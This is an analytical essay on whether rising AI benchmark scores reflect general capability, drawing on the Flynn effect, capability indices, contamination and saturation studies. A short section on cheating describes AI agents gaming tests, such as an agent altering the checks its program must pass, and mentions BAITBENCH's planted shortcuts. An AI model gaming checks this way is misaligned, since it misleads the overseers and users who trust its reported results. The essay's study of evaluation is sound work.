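Scores on AI benchmarks have risen far faster than IQ scores ever did. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to track AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them when the benchmark came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Scores rose similarly on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests reasoning across many academic disciplines. The best score was 8% when *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% with the use of tools.

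Newer models are clearly better at benchmark questions, but this doesn't establish that they are more capable in general. A benchmark gain is a gain in general capability only if the benchmark is no easier for a new model than for an equally capable old one, and the improvement extends well beyond the kind of task the benchmark tests.

### The argument from precedent

The Flynn effect is a reason to doubt that both conditions hold whenever scores rise. The weak form of the argument is that scores can rise without a matching rise in general ability, and the strong form is that this is probably what happens when scores rise.

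| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about people | IQ scores rose on many positively correlated tests, but the gains were not only gains in general intelligence (g) | Most of the rise in IQ scores was not a rise in g |
| Premise about AI | Scores have also risen on many positively correlated benchmarks | Whatever raised people's scores without raising g has a counterpart in AI that is at least as strong |
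| Conclusion | Rising benchmark scores cannot establish a rise in general capability by themselves | Most of the rise in benchmark scores is probably not a rise in general capability |

The weak form needs only one case in which scores rose by more than g could explain, and the human evidence provides one even if g rose somewhat. Its premise about AI is also well supported. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that models' scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together and share a general factor, much as people's scores do. But the conclusion is modest enough that someone who believes AI models are rapidly becoming more capable in general can accept it and point to other evidence.

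The strong form would be much more important if it were right, but both of its premises are doubtful. The human studies do not establish how much of the rise in scores was a rise in g. The premise about AI extends a single historical episode to a very different kind of test-taker. The Flynn effect appeared in dozens of countries, but they were going through similar changes in schooling, work and health, so they do not count as dozens of independent precedents.

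### Who has made the comparison

Few published works connect the Flynn effect with AI scores, and none of the following treats it as a full precedent. The closest is *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), which looks for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI. Chen uses the Flynn effect to argue against defining intelligence as an IQ score, because scores rose more between generations than many scholars think intelligence did. Chen also doubts that the rising IQ scores of newer AI systems show rising intelligence, since their training data may contain material related to the tests. Chen makes these objections separately, but together they come close to the weak form of the argument.

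*Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), a review of AI systems that attempt the test, describes research into the causes of the Flynn effect as important for AI testing. It focuses mainly on what makes intelligence grow, such as better living conditions or challenging activities, and on whether AI developers could learn from these causes.

Kearns (2025) cites a meta-analysis of the Flynn effect in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns writes that human IQ drifts slowly, whereas the population of AI models changes so fast that researchers have trouble finding stable factors in it.

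The closest parallel in method is *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which treats AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as subtests, and tracks the correlations between the benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, though it doesn't cite Flynn. Krakauer remarks that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the literature on human testing, which may be why the comparison with the Flynn effect is so rare.

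### What a capability index takes for granted

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. An early model such as GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, while the best recent models answer nearly every question on older benchmarks correctly. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a composite index that gives each model a single score for general capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted this formula to them:

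score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply scores rise with capability, and it is steep when the benchmark's questions are similarly hard. The logistic function, σ, converts the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

This is nearly the same formula that psychologists use for single questions in item response theory. Written in terms of log-odds, it becomes:

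log-odds of the score = α × C − α × D

The slope α corresponds to a question's discrimination, and −α × D corresponds to its intercept. If a benchmark becomes easier for some models than for others of equal capability, D falls for those models and their intercept rises.

The formula gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, which apply to every model whatever its age or training. The index therefore assumes measurement invariance between old and new models, a condition that IQ tests did not meet in the Dutch, Danish and Estonian comparisons. Ho and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that one number can capture a model's capability, though they say that it cannot.

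The index depends heavily on invariance because most models have been tested on few of the benchmarks. The researchers had about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that would exist if every model had been tested on every benchmark. Many old and new models share few benchmarks, so the index compares them through other models and benchmarks that connect them. Psychologists do something similar when they link two editions of an IQ test by giving both to the same people.

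Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The interval reflects uncertainty in fitting the formula to the data, but not the possibility that benchmarks became easier for newer models in particular.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1, and an old model has a capability of 1. The old model scores σ(2 × (1 − 1)) = σ(0) = 50%.

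A new model has the same capability, but its developers have trained it on many tasks of the kind that appear on the benchmark. This lowers the difficulty by 0.5 for the new model only, and its score is:

σ(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = σ(1) = 73%

The index still uses a difficulty of 1, so it counts the entire score increase as higher capability. A score of 73% requires 2 × (C − 1) = 1, which gives C = 1.5. At 0.55 units a year, the half-unit difference looks like eleven months of progress, although the new model is no more generally capable than the old one.

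Using more benchmarks reduces the error. If this benchmark is one of five with equal weight and the other four are no easier for the new model, the index overstates the model's capability by only about 0.1 units, or two months of progress. But if developers gave each year's models a further advantage of the same size on one benchmark in five, the index would overstate progress every year, and only about 0.45 of a reported 0.55 units would be real growth.

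More benchmarks are no help if all of them become easier by the same amount:

α × (C − (D − 0.5)) = α × ((C + 0.5) − D)

The left side describes a new model with unchanged capability on easier benchmarks, and the right side describes a more capable model on unchanged benchmarks. Both give identical scores, so we cannot tell from the scores which is right. The same problem arises when practice raises people's scores on each subtest in proportion to the subtest's loading. Here, nearly all of the 0.55 units could be an illusion, and the formula would fit no worse.

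An error can also pass from one benchmark to the next. Suppose the new model, whose capability is estimated at 1.5 but is really 1, scores 50% on a second benchmark that nobody trained for. The index will then set that benchmark's difficulty at 1.5 instead of 1. If the slope is again 2, a later model with a real capability of 1.5 will score 73% on it and be rated 2.0, half a unit too high. In practice many benchmarks overlap, so the fit would usually reduce such an error but might not remove it.

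The formula can also be applied to the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4. With a slope of 2, going from 5% to 97.6% would take 3.3 units of capability, or about six years at the rate Ho and colleagues found, but it took 14 months. General capability may have grown much faster than before. The problems may also be close together in difficulty, so that a model able to solve some of them needs little improvement to solve nearly all. (A slope of about 10 would reconcile the rise with the old trend.) Or models may have improved more at this kind of mathematics than at other things. All three could have contributed, and two scores on one benchmark are not enough to separate them.

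### Why models may not be comparable

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers cannot take measurement invariance for granted even between two AI models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of subjects, with 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry. If developers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen material) to answer legal questions better, its average score will rise, but Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen too.

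The number of questions in each subject can greatly affect a model's average score. If law had 85% of the questions and chemistry had 15%, a model that gained 20 percentage points on law and lost 20 on chemistry would raise its average over all the questions by 14 points. A model fine-tuned on chemistry instead could show the reverse changes and lose 14 points. The two models might be equally capable overall, but their averages would be far apart.

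This example shows that invariance can fail, but not that it fails badly in practice. Developers rarely train a leading model on law alone, and an index of many benchmarks is less sensitive to one subject than an average over MMLU questions. But companies seem to have different priorities. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images, and they call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code.

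Sühr and colleagues also discuss a defence of benchmarks. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Benchmarks can therefore be good at identifying the better model even if the scores themselves mean little.

This defence is less helpful for measuring progress over time. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that rankings are stable only when the models learned from the same data, and successive generations of models usually did not. Even a perfectly reliable ranking would show only that this year's model is better than last year's. Researchers need to know how much better the new model is before they can say that progress was fast, or faster than the year before.

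### Skill and intelligence

Scores can mislead even when every benchmark measures all models in the same way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system's intelligence therefore depends on how much prior knowledge and experience it needed, and on how far the new tasks differ from what it already knew. Chollet objects that AI researchers mostly compare the skill of machines and people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games.

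Suppose two models both score 80% on a set of logic puzzles, but one practised on a million similar puzzles and the other on a hundred. They have the same skill, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. With enough practice material, developers could raise a model's score on almost any fixed task without making the model better at learning new tasks.

Chollet's distinction is similar to the one between practice and ability on IQ tests, but it goes further. A model could improve at hundreds of different tasks and pass every invariance test without becoming more intelligent in his sense, if its developers had just given it more practice at each task. Ilić and Gignac similarly ask whether the general factor in AI scores indicates intelligence or achievement. Krakauer reports that they favour achievement and compare it to people's crystallized abilities, which draw on learned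 knowledge.

How much learning efficiency matters depends on what the model is for. An employer who wants a model to draft contracts has little reason to care whether it learned from a hundred examples or a million. Efficiency becomes important when no practice material exists for a task, and such tasks would show whether the model's capability was general. Chollet proposed a test called ARC to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, but once such a test is public, developers can train models for it too.

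### Developers aim at the tests

The strong form of the argument from precedent depends on how similar AI models are to generations of people. One difference makes rising scores without rising general ability more plausible for AI than for people. Schools may have taught twentieth-century children habits that happened to help on IQ tests, but raising IQ scores was not usually the purpose. AI developers know the main benchmarks and publish their scores on them. Krakauer notes that they also optimize their models against these benchmarks, which he describes as a feedback loop with no equivalent in human testing.

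Chen illustrates the risk with two AI systems. System A's training data contain material related to an IQ test and system B's do not, so A may score higher even if B is better at other things. Developers could also train a system separately for each subtest, which would raise its total score without making it more general. Researchers have already built AI systems just to solve IQ test problems. It would be hard to train a whole generation of people this way.

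*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, warns that benchmarks degrade quickly under this kind of pressure. It cites documented cases of contamination, in which a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data, and recommends that evaluators keep some questions secret. Secrecy helps prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it heavily on questions of the same type.

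Aiming at a benchmark can sometimes produce a broader gain, however. A developer who trains a model to solve many kinds of mathematical problem may make it better at mathematics in general, not just at a test. When developers aim at hundreds of benchmarks at once, even narrow gains can add up to a broad one. The model's ability on tasks that no benchmark covers would still be in doubt, but it would be more widely useful than a person who had practised only for an IQ test.

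### Models are few and closely related

AI models do not form a population the way a country's conscripts do. Kearns suspects that companies release only the models that did well in internal testing. Scores selected this way tend to be a little too high, because some of the chosen models were lucky. Many models are also closely related. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many derived from very few originals.

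A thousand AI models derived from a few originals provide much less independent information than a thousand people. Statistical tests may therefore fail to detect that a benchmark has become easier for new models for reasons other than general capability, and researchers may conclude too readily that general capability has risen.

The way researchers estimate loadings can have the same effect. Psychologists usually estimate them within a single generation, but AI researchers often analyse old and new models together. Krakauer found that a steady trend over time accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in models' scores, depending on the benchmark. Large gains will therefore tend to raise a benchmark's loading, which builds in some agreement between gains and loadings. Estimating the loadings from models released at about the same time would make the comparison fairer, though few models may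 be available for any one period.

Sampling matters less for some claims about AI than it did for the Flynn effect, because people who follow AI often care more about the year's best model than the average one. Researchers can study that model without a representative sample of models, and they can give it thousands of questions in an afternoon.

### Benchmarks keep changing

Unlike Norway's conscript test, an AI benchmark rarely stays useful for more than a few years, because the best models all come to score near the maximum and researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Researchers then replace them with harder ones.

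In one respect this makes AI gains more convincing. Developers can't have practised for a benchmark that came out yesterday, so a new model that does much better on it than an old model has probably not just learned the test. If this happens on one new benchmark after another, narrow preparation becomes a less likely explanation, especially when the benchmarks cover very different tasks.

People who write new benchmarks know what current models can and cannot do, and choosing questions with that knowledge can exaggerate later gains. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, and today's best model has an even chance of getting each one right. They let the model try every question once and keep only the 500 or so that it gets wrong. Its first score is 0%, but if it tried the same questions again, it would get about half of them right. A new model with the same capability would therefore appear to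 be a huge advance. The effect is smaller in practice, because models get many hard questions wrong every time, but it still makes the first score too low.

The choice of subjects can also favour newer models. If developers concentrate on mathematics and coding, and researchers respond with new benchmarks in those subjects, an index that includes those benchmarks will increasingly measure what the newest models do best. Part of the rise in the index would then come from the change in tasks. Ho and colleagues add that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models in their data do well on them.

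### The size of the gains

AI benchmark gains are much larger than the gains between human generations. IQ scores rose by about two standard deviations in a century. If the log-odds of answering a question correctly rise by 1.5 for each standard deviation of ability, a gain of that size would raise the log-odds by three, which takes the share of right answers from 50% to 95%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, AI models' log-odds rose by more than twice as much in little more than a year.

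This comparison is only rough, because the two kinds of gain have no common unit. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a forum post whose author disclaims any real background in the subject, compares benchmark scores to a funhouse mirror that stretches some parts of capability and compresses others. An increase from 80% to 90% may require more or less progress than one from 40% to 60%. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how close together the questions are in difficulty.

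A larger gain is not necessarily more general. A chess program can go from losing to beginners to beating the world champion without improving at anything else.

The size of the gains does weaken the strong form in another way. Flynn doubted that the IQ gains were gains in intelligence partly because they would have made earlier generations implausibly unintelligent. That reasoning doesn't work for AI, because GPT-2 was much less capable than today's models, as anyone who has used both can tell. The size of the AI gains is therefore no reason to doubt that they are real, although some of them could still be narrow.

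### Old models can take new tests

Researchers can run a stored AI model beside its successor on questions written after both were trained. The stored model doesn't age or retain anything from earlier tests, and if the new model does better, leaked answers cannot be the reason. Psychologists cannot give a new test to the recruits of 1952 as they were at 18, so they can only compare old records with new ones or test people who have since grown old.

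The new model could still have had more practice at that type of question. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can remove this difference too, by training all the models further on the test task before comparing them. This is like giving the recruits of 1952 and 1982 the same course in abstract puzzles before testing both. If the gap disappears, it was probably due to practice. If most of it remains, either the new model has an ability that practice on these questions doesn't teach, or it learns more from the same practice, which Chollet would count as a sign of intelligence.

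AI researchers can thus run experiments that were never possible for the Flynn effect, so they need not rely on that precedent alone to decide how much of a gain is general. But a retest is fair only if the models take the test under the same conditions. The scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources generally came from models running with different supporting software, and Epoch AI lists better like-for-like comparison among the work still to do. Companies also withdraw old models, and outside researchers can then test them only if the model files are public.

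Tool use makes score gains especially hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so some of its advantage over a model without them may come from searching for facts or running calculations. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person without letting them write anything down. Instead of taking the tools away, researchers could give the older model the same ones. If it could not use them well, that would itself be a difference in capability.

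## Do AI benchmark gains pass the checks that IQ gains failed?

IQ gains failed tests of measurement invariance between generations. No such test of older and newer AI models has been found, but researchers have run several less direct checks, with mixed results. On two major benchmarks, newer models lost their lead over older ones with similar training compute once all the models had the same preparation for the test. However, scores on the benchmarks that companies report showed no clear sign of inflation when compared with scores on those they don't report.

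### The same preparation for old and new models

A newer model may do better on a benchmark because its developers trained it on more tasks of that kind. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, because the model doesn't see the benchmark's own questions. Developers might, for example, mix question-and-answer exercises into the training text. The researchers consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but suspected that it made old and new models hard to compare.

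They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Developers' technical reports began to mention training of this kind in late 2023, so the researchers split the models at November 2023 and fitted this formula:

score = chance level + α × log(compute) + θ × newer + error

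Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, counted from the point where models start to beat chance. "Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is how much higher newer models score, on average, than older models with equal compute. It resembles the direct effect of birth date in the Louisville twin study, with compute in place of ability.

The researchers then trained every model further on the same data and retested them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

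| Newer models' lead at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| After the same extra training for all | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models' lead almost vanished, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training than newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some copies of the older models, those copies outscored the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original lead.

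In their most revealing experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the format of the questions. Researchers normally don't give the model a list of options on ARC, a set of school-level questions, or HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They take its answer to be the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead over older models of equal compute. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all four options listed, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The newer models apparently had no more knowledge, but were better at multiple-choice tests. This is the closest known parallel in AI to an intercept shift on an IQ subtest.

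### How much of the progress this puts in doubt

The experiment concerns only the lead at equal compute. Scores still depended heavily on compute after the extra training, with the formula explaining 99% of the variation in scores on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. Developers have greatly increased compute over the years, and the resulting gains passed the check.

Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with a total rise of 0.55. Even if all of that 0.3 came from practice at the kinds of task on benchmarks, nearly half of the total rise would come from something else. The 0.3 figure is very uncertain, though, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5.

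The extra training may also have improved the older models' underlying abilities. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics examples could become better at mathematics. The equal scores on GSM8K would then mean that the older models had acquired a skill the newer ones already had. This explanation works less well for MMLU, because the experiment with question formats suggests that the models improved at test-taking instead.

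The models in the study also predate the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. No one appears to have repeated the study with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Companies usually keep those models' weights private, so it is hard for outside researchers to give them all the same extra training.

In the closest follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to prepare small open models for a benchmark while teaching them as little new material as possible. They first trained each model on a single question with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the correct answers, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often over many attempts.

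Wang and Heckel applied this preparation to Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Before the preparation, the versions with 7 billion parameters beat the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap was close to zero. Since the original model had seen only one correct answer, it probably had most of the necessary ability already. Wang and Heckel also checked that models did about as well on questions they hadn't practised on, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

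One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think this improved its reasoning. This exception makes the method more credible because it suggests that equal preparation doesn't erase every difference. But Wang and Heckel compared a model with versions derived from it, not an older generation with a newer one. Their results therefore show that practice can produce a 27-point gain, but don't establish that it produced the gains of the past two years.

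### Fresh questions and leaked answers

A simpler worry is contamination, since a model that has seen a benchmark's questions can score well from memory. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions that closely match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

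Memorized answers therefore inflated some models' scores, but they can't explain most of the progress on GSM8K. The experiment with ARC and HellaSwag also suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for newer models' success. The questions in both benchmarks had been public for years, so if newer models had relied mainly on memory, they should have led in the original format too, but they didn't.

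Leaks can be hard to detect. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks, reviews how they happen. Developers often search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but this misses paraphrases and datasets derived from the benchmark. Information can also leak without any question entering the training data. If developers test many versions of a model on the same benchmark and keep the best, they gradually fit the model to that benchmark.

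In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that keeping the questions secret did little to stop the best models' scores from bunching together. This is evidence against leaked questions as the main cause of rising scores, though only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Testing models on new questions doesn't rule out practice effects, because the new problems in GSM1k were of the same type as the old ones. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed models' scores. A model that reasoned from the content of the problem should not be so sensitive to these changes.

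### Benchmarks that companies report and those they don't

If companies train their models for the benchmarks they advertise, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this with their capability index. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading AI companies had ever published a score on it. Because the other benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, the researchers used only benchmarks created since 2024. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others.

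The researchers estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. They included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated the analysis with different anchors. On average, the estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. Random splits often produced gaps as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant.

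With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a larger effect. Ho and colleagues don't say how large, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If gaps from random divisions are normally distributed, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 if the test was two-sided, or 0.16 if it was one-sided. The gap would then have to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant, and the test would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.3 to 0.4. Companies could therefore have gained six months or more of apparent progress on their chosen benchmarks without this test detecting it.

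The design can also hide some kinds of inflation. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, so if special preparation helped every model equally on a reported benchmark, the index would rate that benchmark as easier and no model would appear more capable. Training for reported benchmarks could also raise scores on similar unreported ones, which would narrow the gap between the two.

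Ho and colleagues' result is good evidence against very large score inflation on the advertised benchmarks alone. They also found that the trend hardly changed when they dropped benchmarks at random. Neither result rules out practice that raised scores on most benchmarks at once.

### Do the benchmarks still rise and fall together?

Krakauer tracked the correlations between 14 benchmarks across 39 models. Most models lacked scores on most of the benchmarks, so the main analyses use only four or five benchmarks. For each period, Krakauer calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If this component captures nearly all of the variation, a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on the others very well.

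| Period | Models | Share of differences captured, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% as a sign that models began to specialize, for example in code or in long chains of reasoning. The samples are far too small to establish this. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 among eight models in the earlier period to 0.73 among seven in the later one. For a single pair of benchmarks, a standard test of a drop that size would give a p-value of about 0.4.

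The last figure, 64%, is even weaker evidence. Krakauer also shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models, the first component still captured 64% or more in one shuffle out of 20. This would happen more often with four models, so unrelated benchmarks could easily produce the 64% in the table. Krakauer did not apply this test to the last period, because four models are too few, and calls that result descriptive.

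Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as evidence that models which gain in one area lose in another. But removing the component produces negative correlations even if there are no trade-offs. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, as these did, each model's remaining scores must sum to about zero, so the correlations between benchmarks average about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pattern among the correlations may still be informative, since the two hardest benchmarks, in mathematics and science, remained positively correlated.

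The strongest result is that models beating the score expected for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. Later models tend to be better at everything, which could make benchmarks correlate even if they shared no common ability. Krakauer therefore subtracted from each score the score expected for a model released on that date. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, the general factor's share of the variance (measured by the first component) fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

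In a much larger study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. The gap between this and the smaller study's 77% isn't meaningful because the benchmarks and methods differ too much, but in both studies the general factor accounts for more of the differences than g typically does in people.

Kearns warns that a general factor in AI scores may mostly reflect model size. Larger models do better on nearly every benchmark, so a study that mixes small and large models will find strong correlations between benchmarks even if the models have nothing else in common. A change in these correlations also does not measure how much average capability rose, and the same is true of the possible weakening of the positive manifold in people.

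### How uneven the gains have been

Flynn doubted that a rise in g explained the rise in IQ, partly because gains were uneven across subtests. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They first gave parts of the WAIS-IV to six models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had an IQ of 136 on verbal comprehension and 50 on perceptual reasoning, a gap that would be extraordinary in a person. The perceptual reasoning tasks include matrix puzzles and finding what is missing from a picture.

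Many scores were at the top or bottom of the human scale, so the researchers built their own test, the AIQ Benchmark, with nine subtests and harder questions. They gave it to six Gemini models from Google and six OpenAI models. The table shows scores on five of the subtests for the three larger "Pro" models, because comparing a small early model with a large recent one would mix the effects of size and generation.

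| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| The same kind of puzzle in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing visual patterns | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasize that models learned to solve the algebra puzzles much sooner in words than in pictures. Earlier models did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both. They also call the ability to find missing parts of a picture "largely stagnant", which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 55% to 80%. There are gaps between subtests, but they seem to be closing.

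The gains were unequal. Between the first and last Pro models, the log-odds of a right answer rose by about 4.6 on the picture algebra and 1.2 on the missing parts. Under the capability index's formula, a single rise in capability could produce both gains only if scores on the algebra were about four times as sensitive to capability as scores on the missing parts. There were only 39 algebra questions, so one more mistake by Gemini 3.1 Pro would reduce that ratio to just over three.

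The study can't rule out such a difference in sensitivity, because its statistical model estimates one overall gain for each new Gemini version and doesn't test whether the subtests gained different amounts.

In Norway and Spain, some scores rose while others fell, which a change in one ability can't explain. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on all nine AIQ subtests, which is compatible with a large general gain plus extra gains on particular tasks. A single number also predicts scores on other benchmarks fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 71% of the variation.

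Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study, was still weak on some visual tasks. It got about 80% right on completing patterns and on finding missing parts, compared with at least 97% on the other seven subtests, including 100% on all four tests of working memory. Since it did well on the picture algebra, the difficulty is probably not with pictures in general.

### What ceilings do to the comparison

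A ceiling on scores can make gains look more uneven than they are. Gemini 1.5 Pro already scored 96.7% on the AIQ vocabulary test, so later models had little room to improve. The small gain on that subtest is therefore weak evidence of whether their verbal ability rose.

Ceilings can also weaken correlations. If all the best models score between 95% and 97% on a benchmark, the differences between them are mostly luck, and luck on one benchmark doesn't predict success on another. This could explain part of the fall in correlations that Krakauer attributes to specialization, because GSM8K and some of his other benchmarks were close to their ceilings by the later periods.

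The problem is common. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

A value near 1 means the five best models are practically tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had values of at least 0.7, classed as high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, but this trend was not statistically significant.

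The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions. Their method treats the benchmark as having 100 questions, which gives a standard error of four points and a saturation of 0.78. With all 10,000, the standard error would be 0.4 points and saturation would be practically zero. The method is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

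Models can also tie at scores well below 100%, for example because many of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong or because the models all lack the same skill. If they lack a skill, a new training method could make the benchmark useful again. Scores can therefore plateau while capability is still rising, and they can also rise steeply without a general gain in capability.

### Points gained by cheating

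Some AI agents raise their scores by exploiting a flaw in the test. For example, an agent asked to write a program that passes certain checks might alter the checks. If a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark and passes a tenth of the others by cheating, it will score 55%. The extra five points are like an intercept shift.

A flawed test may not affect all models equally, because some may cheat more often than others. Two models with the same ability could get very different scores if only one exploits the flaw. The planted shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* offer a way to measure such differences. Researchers would have to give similar tasks to both older and newer models to find out whether cheating has added to the gains between generations.

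### The test that is still missing

None of these checks examines whether AI benchmarks are invariant, which Wicherts and colleagues examined for IQ tests and Flieller for single questions. Some researchers apply item response theory to AI benchmarks, but for other purposes. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from one set of models, then treats those values as fixed when it scores a new model, which assumes invariance without testing it.

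*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) comes closer. It examines whether a benchmark's questions keep the same order of difficulty in translation. The same models take every version, so the study compares languages rather than generations of models. It does not include a formal test for biased questions, because such a test has to match the groups on ability, and the language of a test affects how well models do.

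Matching models by score is also the main difficulty in comparing generations, because the best new models are far ahead of the best old ones. Researchers could instead compare a small recent model with a large older one that has the same total score. If the benchmark measures both in the same way, they should tend to get the same questions right. If the recent model does better on standard textbook problems and worse on unusual ones, the models would differ in what they can do despite their equal totals. Researchers would need many such pairs, but they could use open models whose files are still available.

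### Scales based on what a task demands

Another approach is to rate questions' difficulty without using models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced one such system, ADeLe. It rates each question on 18 scales, most of them for kinds of reasoning or knowledge, from 0 (none needed) to 5 or more. On the spatial reasoning scale, copying a text is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

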